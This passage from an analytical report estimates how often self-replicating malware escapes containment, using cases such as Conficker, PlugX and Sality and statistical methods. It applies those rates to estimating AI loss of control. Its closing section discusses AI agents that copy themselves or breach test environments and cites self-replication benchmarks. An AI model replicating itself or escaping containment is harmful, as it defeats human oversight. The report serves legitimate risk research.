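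Conficker counts as uncontained under the one-year rule. It peaked around the end of 2010, two years after its discovery. Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown* put the early plateau at 5.5 to 6 million machines, probably including some reinfected ones. If at least 0.9 percent of them dropped out each week, as they did later, a steady 6 million required about 54,000 new infections a week, or 230,000 a month. That is above the rule's threshold of 1 percent of the worst month's infections, which would be only 100,000 even if Conficker had infected 10 million machines that month.

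It is unclear whether Conficker was uncontainable. Defenders had a patch, removal tools and the addresses of most infected machines, but the clean-up campaigns could only ask owners to act. The Conficker Working Group listed clean-up as its greatest failure, but nobody has shown that a campaign with authority over the machines would also have failed.

### PlugX, a worm without an operator

The authorities had a chance to delete copies of a later worm, a variant of PlugX, directly. PlugX is a remote-control program that several Chinese hacking groups have used for more than 15 years. The variant, compiled in July 2020, copies itself to USB drives. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid a group known as Mustang Panda to develop the variant. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB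 worm takes its act on the road* describes outbreaks that began in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and appeared in Ghana, 10,000 miles away, the following January.

The user of an infected drive sees what looks like an ordinary link to the files. Opening it starts the worm, which shows the real files, installs itself on the computer and infects any other drive plugged in later. The worm also contacts a fixed internet address for commands. In September 2023 Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the French security company Sekoia noticed that the address no longer responded. They took it over for $7 and received about 1,000 requests a second.

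Aimé and Meslay report in *Unplugging PlugX* that they saw 2.5 million IP addresses from more than 170 countries in the first six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. Security Affairs called the larger number "unique infections", which is almost certainly wrong. If about 95,000 machines connected each day and each got a new address once a week, they would produce about 2.5 million addresses in six months without a single new infection. The daily figure is the better guide, though it is too low because it misses machines that shared an address or were switched off. It also showed no sign of falling, with SecurityWeek giving just over 100,000 for early April 2024.

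The worm doesn't check who is running its server, so Sekoia could send it commands. One of these makes PlugX delete itself from the computer, and the same short reply works on every infected machine. But the command leaves the USB drive infected, and the drive can reinfect the computer the next time someone opens it. Aimé and Meslay also wrote a program that cleans both, but it works only on drives that are plugged in when it runs, and it rearranges and deletes files on them. They concluded that spreading by USB made the worm "nearly unstoppable". That describes eradication better than containment, because an unused drive keeps its copy of the worm for years but infects nobody until someone uses it.

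Sekoia let each country's police or cybersecurity agency decide whether to clean the infected machines on its territory, an arrangement it called "sovereign disinfection". The Record reports that the researchers feared legal trouble if they deleted software from strangers' computers on such a scale themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole logs, 22 expressed interest in active removal and ten carried it out, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor and the French Gendarmerie. The campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses. The average was about eleven per address, perhaps because several infected machines shared one address or because infected drives brought the worm back.

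In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last expired on January 3, 2025, it had deleted the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) quotes the FBI as saying that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The FBI may still have reached most of the American machines, because the two figures would match if each machine had used only about eleven addresses in those sixteen months.

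The French-led and American removal totals may overlap. Even without overlap, they come to fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the addresses that contacted Sekoia's server on a typical day. The worm was probably uncontained, because a steady daily count suggests that new infections were replacing the machines that dropped out. But the removals began two years after the 2022 outbreaks and covered only a few countries, so they are not evidence that the worm was uncontainable.

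### Takedowns that left copies behind

The Retadup worm shows why an analyst should hesitate to close a case after a successful removal. Researchers discovered it spreading on USB drives in 2017. In 2019, French police and the security company Avast took over its server and used it to make the copies delete themselves, which removed 850,000 infections and shut down the botnet.

In 2024 somebody began re-registering Retadup's old domain names. *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the new servers send infected machines commands to download other malware, and that nobody knows whether the original author is behind them. *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a 2017 copy of the worm could still exchange commands with its server in August 2026. In the first nine months of 2026,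 Kaspersky's software blocked Retadup on about 15,000 computers, most of them in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia.

As Antipov points out, the 850,000 were infected machines and the 15,000 are failed attempts, so the two numbers don't measure a decline. They don't settle the coding either, because the threshold is 1 percent of the monthly peak, and the peak depends on how the infections were spread over time. If the 850,000 infections had built up evenly over two years, the peak would be about 35,000 a month and the threshold about 350. If they had all happened in one month, the threshold would be 8,500. Kaspersky's figure of about 1,700 blocked attempts a month lies between the two thresholds and covers only one company's customers. The analyst also has to decide whether old copies survived on computers and drives, as Antipov suggests, or someone released the worm again. A second release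 would get its own row and leave the 2019 ending in place.

Sality, a virus that infects program files, had run for 23 years when investigators cut off its operator on August 31, 2026. Its infected machines passed commands to one another, so there was no central server to seize. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), each infected machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still there, but it accepted any machine that answered correctly. The security company used these checks to replace the genuine entries with its own servers.

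CyberScoop describes the Sality botnet as dismantled and reports that it infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime. About 15,000 machines were infected at the end, and CrowdStrike warns that the malware on them remains active. Sality attaches itself to programs and spreads through shared folders and removable drives without its operator's help, so cutting off the operator does not by itself stop the spread. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says that Shadowserver is working with internet providers to find and notify the victims. The connections that CrowdStrike's servers now receive from infected machines should show how many of them the owners clean.

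### Endings by a changed environment

A replicator can also disappear because the machines it needs go out of use. The Brain virus may be an example. White and colleagues attributed its decline to the arrival of hard disks, but Solomon attributed it to alert users. Old records could help test both explanations. Brain should have lasted longest among people whose PCs had no hard disk if hardware was responsible, but it should have declined even among them if users were removing it.

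No count of Brain infections by type of PC exists to settle this. An analyst can record the cause as disputed and calculate the base rate twice, once counting Brain as contained and once as having died out. Either way, Brain may not have been eradicated, because a surviving infected diskette would still infect a PC old enough to start from it.

The causes of a decline are hard to separate, even with good data. Conficker couldn't infect Windows 7, so it lost potential victims whenever people upgraded from older versions of Windows. Asghari and colleagues compared its decline with the falling market share of Windows XP and Vista and found only a weak correlation across countries (0.26). In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the share of people using those systems, so upgrades alone could have accounted for the decline there if owners of infected PCs had upgraded as often as everyone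 else. They evidently upgraded less often, and the decline was some mixture of upgrades and clean-up that the data can't separate.

Why a release stopped spreading matters if the result is to guide expectations about a new replicator. Clean-up depends on tools and effort that defenders could apply again. Defenders don't control when new hardware or a new version of Windows arrives, and it may be many years before either one stops a replicator that runs on current machines.

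### Persistence as survival data

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a study ends before all the patients have died. They may know that a patient lived at least five years, but not how much longer. They call such an observation censored and keep it in the analysis as a minimum survival time. A replicator that was still spreading when someone last checked can go into the table the same way.

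Each release needs a starting date, a time to containment, a time to eradication and the date of the last good observation. Times in the table below are counted from the date when someone other than the author first identified the replicator, and a plus sign marks a censored time.

| Release | First identified | Years to containment | Years to eradication | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | November 1988 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 | Administrators removed it within days |
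| Stuxnet | June 2010 | 2.0 | 3.5+ | Stop date in 2012; copies still running in 2014 |
| PlugX USB worm | August 2022 | 1.6+ | 2.0+ | Steady daily count in April 2024; FBI removals from August 2024 |
| Conficker | November 2008 | 2.1+ | 6.5+ | Peak at the end of 2010; later sinkhole counts |
| Retadup | 2017 | 9+, disputed | 9+ | Blocked infections in 2026 |
| Sality | 2003 | 23+ | 23+ | Infected machines in August 2026 |

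The entries for Retadup and Sality depend on two uncertain assumptions, that the 2026 infections descend from the original releases and that they still exceed the 1 percent threshold. Conficker's time to containment stops at 2.1 years because a shrinking sinkhole count doesn't measure how many infections were new.

The usual way to combine such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It calculates the share of cases that last beyond time t as

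S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × ...

with one factor for each time up to t at which a containment occurred. Here d is the number of releases contained at that time, and n is the number that were still uncontained and under observation just before it. The Morris worm was one of six, so the first factor is 5/6. By the time Stuxnet stopped, the PlugX observations had ended, which left four releases in view and gives a second factor of 3/4. The estimated share still uncontained after two years is 5/6 × 3/4, or 62.5 percent.

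Simpler methods give misleading results with the same six cases. An analyst who dropped the censored releases would keep only the Morris worm and Stuxnet and conclude that everything is contained within about two years. An analyst who treated each release's last observation as its containment would put the share still uncontained at 50 percent, because PlugX would count as contained at 1.6 years. With so few cases, one disputed case also matters a great deal. If Retadup's removal in 2019 counts as containment, dated for simplicity at the same two-year mark as Stuxnet's, the share falls to 5/6 × 2/4, or 42 percent. None of these percentages describes replicators in general, since five of the six releases were included because they lasted.

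The estimator assumes that observation ends for reasons unrelated to the replicator's spread. This is often false for malware. A company may shut down a sinkhole because hardly any machines still contact it, and the estimator will then treat a nearly extinct worm as if it had the same prospects as worms still under observation. The analyst should record why observation stopped, along with the last count, and should not enter "died out" releases as censored, because that would imply that they might still be spreading.

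Starting to count late causes the opposite problem. Sekoia began counting PlugX machines more than a year after the first reports, and if the worm had died out before then, Sekoia would have found nothing to count. If a release enters the table only because a later sinkhole found it alive, it should join n on the date the sinkhole started. Adding it from the date of discovery would credit it for a period it had to survive to be noticed.

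## Computing the rate and its uncertainty

A base rate needs a record of the releases that failed as well as those that lasted. The best one is still IBM's log of virus incidents at large companies, which Kephart and White compared with their laboratory's whole virus collection around the end of 1991.

### The share in the 1991 figures

Kephart and White don't give the exact size of the collection. They write that it held more than 700 viruses, that over 600 had never appeared in an incident, and that 15 to 20 percent had. If 600 unseen viruses made up 80 percent of the collection, it held 600/0.80 = 750. If they made up 85 percent, it held 706. Since the number unseen was somewhat above 600, 750 is a reasonable figure, and it fits the whole range of 15 to 20 percent. At 15 percent, about 112 viruses had been seen and 638 had not. At 20 percent, 150 had been seen and 600 had not.

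The share then depends on what the analyst counts as an event.

| Event counted | Viruses | Share of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in any incident, in any year | 112 to 150 | 15 to 20% |
| Seen in an incident during 1991 | 83 | 11% |
| Among the ten most common in 1991 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Among the four most common in 1991 | 4 | 0.5% |

All of these are proxies for uncontained spread. Under the coding rule, a virus counts as uncontained if it was still infecting new machines, at more than 1 percent of its peak rate, a year after someone identified it. An incident shows only that the virus reached a company once. A virus in the top ten was common, but it may have been too new for the one-year test. Joshi, the third most common virus in North America, first reached the monitored PCs in late 1990. A virus that kept infecting a few machines a month for years could meet the rule without coming near the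 top ten.

Kephart and White took a rising or stable number of incidents as a sign that a virus was sustaining itself in the world at large. Stoned and Joshi were rising and Bouncing Ball was stable, while Jerusalem had levelled off or begun to decline and Brain was nearly extinct. The number of viruses with a stable or rising trend would match the coding rule most closely, but Kephart and White say only that there were "many" besides the ones they plotted.

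Even the top ten depends on who compiled it. Eight viruses appeared in both the top ten from IBM's North American incidents and the top ten from Dataquest's survey. An analyst who counted every virus on either list would have twelve, or 1.6 percent.

### An interval for ten in 750

Kephart and White counted every virus in the collection, so 10/750 describes 1991 without sampling error. Uncertainty arises when an analyst uses that fraction to make predictions. Suppose each new virus has the same unknown probability p of becoming as common as those ten. A range of values of p could easily have produced ten such viruses in 750, and the interval gives that range.

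A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about p before seeing the data. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice for an analyst who wants the result to depend almost entirely on the data. Its density is proportional to p^(−1/2)·(1 − p)^(−1/2), and it has about the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to the data. Its main advantage is that the conclusions are the same whether the analyst uses the probability p or the odds p/(1 − p).

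The probability of ten successes and 740 failures is proportional to p^10·(1 − p)^740. Multiplying this by the prior gives

p^9.5·(1 − p)^739.5

which is a beta distribution with parameters 10.5 and 740.5. Its mean is 10.5/751, or 1.4 percent, and its middle 95 percent runs from 0.7 to 2.4 percent. (Any spreadsheet with an inverse beta function will give both ends.) A flat prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely at the start, gives the same interval to one decimal place.

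The top of the interval for the top-ten share is 3.4 times the bottom. Changing the definition from "among the ten most common" to "seen in any incident" multiplies the share by 11 to 15, so the definition affects the result much more than sampling error does. Even the lowest figure for "any incident" is more than six times the top of the top-ten interval.

The interval is also less reliable than it looks, because every collection has a top ten and the numerator would have been ten whatever happened. The calculation makes sense only if the analyst treats "top ten" as a threshold, such as causing at least as many incidents as the tenth-ranked virus did in 1991.

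The calculation also treats the 750 viruses as independent, although many were variants of one another. Suppose they behaved like 150 groups of five, with each group succeeding or failing together, and two groups succeeded. The share is still 1.3 percent, but the interval now runs from 0.3 to 4.2 percent.

### Correcting the numerator and the denominator

The collection is only a rough count of releases. We can instead start from the viruses seen in incidents, about 130 (the middle of the range), and assume that each of them took hold. Multiplying by R/(R − 1), the number of releases per established outbreak, adds the releases that died out unnoticed. That gives 163 releases if R was 5, 650 if it was 1.25, and 1,430 if it was 1.1. These figures replace the 750, which should not be multiplied by the same factor because the collection already contains viruses that failed, and many failures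 would be counted twice.

The numerator needs a correction for uncontained viruses that never became common. If an analyst investigated the 73 viruses outside the top ten and found that 15 met the coding rule, the numerator would rise from 10 to 25. A stricter analyst might accept only the four most common viruses, which would lower the numerator to 4. The table shows the share for each combination.

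| Uncontained releases | 130 releases (seen in incidents only) | 163 releases (R = 5) | 650 releases (R = 1.25) | 750 releases (whole collection) | 1,430 releases (R = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 19% | 15% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The largest share is almost 70 times the smallest. The Jeffreys interval runs from 0.1 to 0.7 percent for the smallest and from about 13 to 27 percent for the largest, so either interval, reported alone, would seem to rule out the other share.

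Two further corrections have less predictable effects. The Chao1 bound implies that IBM's log for 1991 missed at least 18 viruses that were circulating within its reach. Adding 18 contained releases to the 130 lowers the share for ten uncontained releases only from 7.7 to 6.8 percent, but if all 18 were uncontained, the share rises to 19 percent. The other correction removes viruses too new for the one-year test. If 250 of the 750 were that new, including three of the top ten, the share changes only from 10/750, or 1.3 percent, to 7/500, or 1.4 percent.

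R and the number of missed cases are unknown facts about the past. An analyst can account for both with a Monte Carlo simulation, which means giving each a probability distribution, drawing values from them thousands of times and recalculating the share each time. This produces one wider interval. Halstead and Righetti used this method to estimate the expected damage from future worms, and tried two shapes of distribution for their inputs. Median results under the two shapes typically differed by less than 20 percent, while the 90 percent intervals spanned one to two orders of magnitude, so the choice of shape mattered little compared with how unsure people were about the inputs.

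The analyst chooses the definition of an event, so the definition shouldn't go into the simulation, and each one should have its own result. Averaging 17 percent for "seen in any incident" with 1.3 percent for "top ten" would give about 9 percent, which isn't the frequency under either definition.

### An annual rate from the major worms

Estimating how often such events happen, rather than how often a release leads to one, requires a count per year. Halstead and Righetti's list of seventeen major worms is the usual starting point. Each worm had to affect a "significant" number of companies and have a public source claiming it caused more than $800 million in damage. Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the data, told Halstead and Righetti that more than ten companies would plausibly count as significant and more than 25 definitely would.

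The list covers 26 years, from 1998 to 2023, so the average is 17/26, or 0.65 a year. The simplest model for such a count is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently of each other at a constant rate λ. The chance of at least one event in t years is then

1 − e^(−λt)

which is 48 percent for a single year at λ = 0.65. Kephart and White used the same formula to show what Dataquest's incident rate for 1990 meant for companies of different sizes. At 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs, a company with 100 PCs had a 4.1 percent chance of at least one incident that year, and a company with 10,000 had a 98.5 percent chance.

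The Jeffreys prior for a Poisson rate λ is proportional to λ^(−1/2). After x events in t years, the posterior is a gamma distribution with shape x + 0.5 and rate t. The intervals below come from this posterior.

| Years | Major worms | Worms per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2023 | 17 | 0.65 | 0.40 to 1.02 |
| 1998–2004 | 13 | 1.86 | 1.04 to 3.09 |
| 2005–2023 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.50 |
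| 2009–2023 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.43 |

The interval for the whole period contains neither the rate before 2005 nor the rate after it, so the first row alone gives a fairly precise estimate of a rate that never applied for long.

The list selects worms by cost rather than by whether they were contained, so it includes WannaCry but not Stuxnet. The 2024 version of Johansmeyer's data included Stuxnet with a loss of $2.9 billion, but Halstead and Righetti left it out because they did not think it had caused more than $800 million in damage. Storm is on the list, although Bontchev described its files as Trojans that did not copy themselves.

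*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) extends the data to 24 events up to 2024. It includes the same seventeen worms, none later than 2017. One of the other events is the Chernobyl virus of 1998, which spreads by infecting program files, so counting all self-replicating malware would give eighteen.

Johansmeyer acknowledges weaknesses in the loss estimates, many of which come from popular articles that list the worst viruses in history without explaining their figures. For several events, the only source is mi2g, a British consultancy that critics accused of exaggeration. Johansmeyer rejected the FBI's $80 million estimate for the Melissa worm as an outlier and used $1.3 billion. Using the FBI's figure would remove Melissa from Johansmeyer's list. Sasser stays on the list only because adjusting for inflation raises its estimated loss from $500 million in 2004 to $960 million in 2025 dollars.

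The loss threshold affects the rate less than the choice of years does. Johansmeyer calculates that using WannaCry's loss as the cutoff would remove 12 of the 24 events and using NotPetya's would remove 14. Eleven worms would remain in the first case and ten in the second, so the rate for 1998 to 2024 would fall from 0.63 a year to 0.41 or 0.37. By comparison, the rate differs ninefold between the years before 2005 and the years after.

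A threshold matters much more when only two events meet it. Halstead and Righetti's annual figure of about 13 percent counts data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion. They put WannaCry at about $1 billion, while Johansmeyer uses $4 billion. If WannaCry actually cost $900 million, only NotPetya would count and the rate would halve.

### Why a constant rate fails

If the rate had been constant, each of the seventeen worms would have had a 7/26 chance of falling in the first seven years. We would expect between four and five in those years, but there were thirteen. The chance of thirteen or more is about 3 in 100,000, though this overstates the evidence against a constant rate because the break at 2005 was chosen after seeing the data. A second check, which doesn't require choosing a break, is to compare the variance of the yearly counts with their mean. In a Poisson process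 with a constant rate the two are equal on average, but here the variance is 2.6 times the mean. Eighteen of the 26 years had no major worm, while 2001 had four and 2003 had five.

Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline partly to Microsoft, which introduced regular patching in 2003 in response to the worms. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5 to 90 percent. Attacks also took more work to develop. They cite an estimate that ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000, took two person-weeks to write, and they think WannaCry and NotPetya each needed at least a person-year of work by people with the skills of a state agency.

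The attackers' motives changed too. Many of the early worms seem to have come from individuals who wanted to cause disruption or show what they could do. The later ones came from criminal groups and states, which have more to lose from an outbreak that attracts attention. The rate after 2005 therefore reflects attackers' motives as well as their abilities, and either could change again.

Microsoft's response also breaks the assumption of independence. In a Poisson process, the count in one year has no effect on the next, but if a bad year for worms leads to better defences, it lowers the number of worms in later years.

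WannaCry and NotPetya were not independent events, because both used EternalBlue, the most important of the exploits stolen from the National Security Agency. The Shadow Brokers leaked it on April 14, 2017. WannaCry used it 28 days later and NotPetya 74 days later. (NotPetya's developers may have had access to the exploits by February, in which case the common cause was the theft rather than the leak.) The count for the roughly sixteen years since 2009 is therefore two if each worm is treated as a separate event, or one if the stolen exploits are treated as the event.

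Clustering can change how attacks are spread across years without changing the expected number. Suppose that attacks occur independently at a rate of 0.125 a year. The chance of at least one in a given year is 11.8 percent, and the chance of two or more is 0.7 percent. If leaks instead occur at half that rate and each leads to two attacks, the chance of at least one attack falls to 6.1 percent, and the chance of two or more rises to the same 6.1 percent. Years with no attacks and years with several both become more common, which matters to anyone who has to respond to several outbreaks at once.

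The same problem affects estimates that combine separate groups of attackers. Halstead and Righetti estimate the probability pᵢ of an attack by each of five classes, from lone hobbyists to large state teams, and combine the probabilities as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). This is correct if the classes act independently, but a public leak violates that assumption by giving all five the same weapon in the same week.

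A standard way to allow for clusters is the compound Poisson process, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take as a starting point for estimating catastrophic harm from AI. Events arrive at a constant rate, and each has a random size Z. The total after t years is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events up to that time. In their model Z is the loss from each event, but it could equally be the number of worms that follow a leak. Carpenter and colleagues call this model simplistic and go on to extend it. Their main objection applies to any rate taken from history. They call it the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. A rate from the worm list contains no information about kinds of event that have never happened.

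Fitting a declining curve to the worm counts and extending it is risky, because a curve that fits past data well can still predict badly. When Kephart and White tested a similar idea on their own data, an exponential curve fitted the first three quarters of 1990 very well. It implied that incidents would increase ninefold by the end of 1991, but they increased by a factor of 2.5. The risk is a particular concern for worms because the conditions behind their decline may have changed. Halstead and Righetti believe that major worms stayed rare after 2009 because too few people could write powerful exploits, and they report that AI models became dramatically better at writing exploits in 2026.

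The direction of the trend also depends on which events are counted. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* finds that cyber catastrophes of all kinds have become more frequent and less severe. None of the four recent ones in Johansmeyer's data, from 2023 and 2024, was a worm. They include two attacks on companies that many others depended on and the CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a faulty software update. Johansmeyer's earlier count of 21 events, published by War on the Rocks, ends before these four.

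Breaking the record into periods is safer than using a single average, if the analyst explains why the chosen period resembles the case being estimated. An analyst estimating the rate for worms on patched Windows machines could start in 2005, reasoning that automatic updates had just become standard.

### When the count is zero

Johansmeyer's data contain no major worm from 2018 to 2024. Zero events in seven years does not mean that the rate is zero, and a simple rule gives an upper limit. If the annual rate is λ, the chance of no events in t years is e^(−λt). The analyst finds the rate at which this chance is only 5 percent:

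e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same limit, 3/n, applies to the probability per release after n releases without an event. For seven years without an event, the limit is 3/7, or 0.43 worms a year, so a rate of one every two or three years is hard to exclude.

The limit is valid only if the analyst chose the period without looking at when the events happened. Starting in 2018 breaks that condition because the last worms on the list came in 2017, which guaranteed a count of zero. The count is four for 2005 to 2024, a period whose starting date was chosen for an independent reason.

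In part of their analysis, Halstead and Righetti use a weaker limit, one divided by the number of years without an attack. They assume that North Korea could have launched a major worm from 1998 to 2009, note that no state team of its class did so, and derive an upper bound of 8 percent a year. But if the true probability had been 8 percent a year, twelve years would have passed without an attack about 35 percent of the time, so the quiet period is poor evidence against a higher figure. The rule of three gives 25 percent, and the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), gives 22 percent. For broadly destructive worms from the most capable states, with none in 26 years, their bound of 4 percent becomes about 11 percent. Their final estimates for these groups also draw on arguments about motives, which may justify lower numbers, but the absence of attacks alone does not.

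No release has yet been shown to be uncontainable. Applying the rule of three to all 750 viruses, for an upper limit of 0.4 percent (3/750), would be a mistake because nobody seriously tried to stop most of them. If a search found twenty serious attempts and all of them succeeded, the rule would give an upper limit of 15 percent (3/20) for the chance that the next one fails.

### How nuclear engineers estimate rare events

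Nuclear engineers have a similar shortage of data. Reactor cores have melted too rarely to estimate the risk at a particular plant by counting meltdowns, so engineers divide an accident into steps for which more data exist. They estimate how often disturbances such as a loss of outside power occur and how likely each safety system is to fail when needed, then combine the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003) sets out the statistical methods for each step.

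The handbook gives the Jeffreys prior for analysts with no useful prior information. The estimated frequency after x events in t years is (x + 0.5)/t, and the estimated probability of failure after x failures in n demands is (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). Neither is zero when x is zero. For the 2018 to 2024 worm list, the first formula gives 0.5/7, or about 0.07 a year. This is a best estimate and the 0.43 from the rule of three is an upper limit, so the two don't conflict.

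Engineers usually have prior information, such as the record of similar plants, and have to decide how much weight to give it. For worms, that information might be the record from 2005 to 2017, which has four events in thirteen years, or 0.31 a year. Giving those years full weight means adding them to the later seven, which makes the estimate 4.5/20, or 0.23 a year. The handbook also describes a much weaker prior, which keeps the average of 0.31 but gives it only as much weight as half an event. At that rate, half an event takes 0.5/0.31, or about 1.6 years, so the estimate is 0.5/(1.6 + 7), or 0.06 a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost four, and the only difference in their assumptions is how relevant the older worms are.

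The handbook also has engineers check the data before using a constant rate. They look for a trend over time, sources that differ too much to combine, and events that occur together because of a common cause. The worm list fails at least the checks for a trend and for common causes.

The same approach splits the malware rate into the chance that a release takes hold and the chance that defenders then fail to stop it. Both factors can be estimated from more evidence than a direct count of uncontained releases would have.

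### What a published estimate should state

Another analyst should be able to recalculate a published rate and change any assumption in it. For the 1991 share, a short statement would be enough:

*Ten of about 750 DOS viruses known to IBM at the end of 1991, or 1.3 percent, were the most common in incidents at the companies it monitored that year. The 95 percent interval is 0.7 to 2.4 percent, with a Jeffreys prior and viruses treated as independent. The 750 is an inference from "over 600" unseen viruses and a seen share of 15 to 20 percent. A place in the top ten stands in for uncontained spread, which nobody measured. The share includes no correction for unrecorded releases or missed cases; plausible corrections move it to between 0.3 and 19 percent.*

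A report of an annual rate also needs to include the first and last years and why they were chosen, the damage threshold and which year's currency it uses, and how events with a common cause are treated. If the count is zero, the report should label the figure as an upper limit or a best estimate, since these can differ by a factor of six.

A table of cases, with a source for each entry, should accompany the result. Johansmeyer publishes the competing loss estimates for every event, so a reader can see that the loss chosen for Melissa is $1.3 billion in two of the tables and $2.3 billion in a third. Halstead and Righetti link to their spreadsheets and simulation code. The table should also include rejected cases and the reason for each rejection. Halstead and Righetti explain in a footnote why they left out Stuxnet, so anyone who disagrees can add it and recalculate the rate.

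## Using the rate in an estimate of AI loss of control

A rate calculated from malware can supply only part of an estimate of AI loss of control. Consider AI systems that can copy themselves to other machines. The expected number of uncontained releases of such systems per year is

F = r × e × u

where r is the number released each year, e is the chance that a release establishes itself, and u is the chance that nobody then stops it within the stated time. The malware record is evidence about e and u only. It contains no information about how often people will release self-copying AI systems, or how often such systems will get out of test environments.

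IBM's figures for 1991 give rough values for e and u. About 130 of 750 known viruses had appeared in an incident, so e is about 17 percent. The ten most common viruses that year were about 7.7 percent of those 130, which gives u. The product of e and u is the familiar 1.3 percent. That figure already includes e, so multiplying it by 17 percent again would make the answer about six times too low. If an AI system has already established itself on many machines, e is 1 and the estimate is 7.7 percent.

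The units of r have to match those of the share. IBM counted distinct viruses, and people may have released each one many times, so r should go up by only one if a thousand people launch copies of the same AI replicator.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes two routes to a release. People can deploy a self-replicating AI agent on purpose, or an agent can copy itself on its own initiative. The two routes add up:

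r = deliberate releases per year + (runs per year × chance of a breach per run)

With a million runs a year and a one-in-a-million chance of a breach per run, the second route contributes an average of one release a year. Incident counts from AI laboratories may eventually make it possible to estimate that chance.

Results from tests of AI systems could also replace the malware values for e and u. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades language models on two scales, one for making a working copy and one for whether the copying persists across different computing environments. (Its "R-score" is unrelated to the reproduction number.) The persistence scale is the closer of the two to u, but u also depends on how well defenders respond, which a test of the model's abilities can't measure.

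Multiplying the factors' averages gives too low an estimate if the factors rise together. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI systems are weak, there are 0.2 releases a year, and 0.5 percent of them prove uncontained. In the other, AI systems are strong, there are 4 releases a year, and 5 percent prove uncontained. The averages are 2.1 releases and 2.75 percent, which multiply to 0.058 uncontained releases a year. The average across the two futures is actually 0.1 a year, about 1.7 times as high. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind in their method, which doesn't account for more attackers trying when success becomes more likely.

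### How published methods use history

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Nuclear engineers' methods rely on assessors being able to list the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues consider these methods a poor fit for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended settings and can hide its own errors.

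Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline, the risk without any AI, relying heavily on historical frequencies. They then ask experts how much an AI system of a given ability would raise each number. This works for cybercrime because criminals were breaking into computers long before they had language models. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline, presumably because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. The malware rate is therefore an analogy with a different kind of program, and an analyst can't use it as a baseline and add the effect of AI to it.

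They also tested whether a cybersecurity expert would notice wrong probabilities. He reviewed twelve, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. A similar test would be less reassuring for loss of control, because no expert has seen enough cases to recognise a wrong number.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) rely much less on historical frequencies in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They warn that AI abilities change too quickly for past failures to be a reliable guide to future ones. Assessors trace the steps from an AI system's abilities to a possible harm, record their assumptions, and place the likelihood in a broad band instead of giving a single probability. The bands span orders of magnitude, which suits the malware share because plausible corrections put it anywhere from 0.3 to 19 percent. An assessor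 could use the share to help choose a band, but not to justify a precise probability.

Halstead and Righetti use history partly as a check. They estimate how much AI would increase the damage from worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply the chance that the class could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one member would want to, and by the damage it would do. They then repeat the calculation for a world with a freely downloadable AI model that has no safeguards. In this scenario, the model lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop, within three months, exploits that spread through widely used software without any action by the victim.

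They also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Of the 33 people they invited, 21 responded in mid-2025: eight cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", who had done well in forecasting tournaments. Only four experts took part in a second wave that winter, along with 13 superforecasters. Respondents in both waves estimated the parts of the model, and those in the first wave also estimated the overall risk in 2026.

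| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Record since 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% | One in 16 years, or 6% |
| The same, with the AI ability described | 41% | 15% | None |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion | About $1 billion a year |
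| The same, with the AI ability described | $67 billion | $33 billion | None |

The respondents' baseline probabilities are close to the historical rate, but their baseline damage estimates are at least ten times higher than the historical record supports. Halstead and Righetti found those damage figures implausible and gave more weight to their other estimates. The record is thin, with only NotPetya reaching $10 billion in damage, but it was enough to cast doubt on the damage figures.

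Their model can't simply be extended to loss of control. It has no separate factor for whether anyone stops the worm, because the damage estimate already includes that. It also excludes worms that use AI to change their own code after release.
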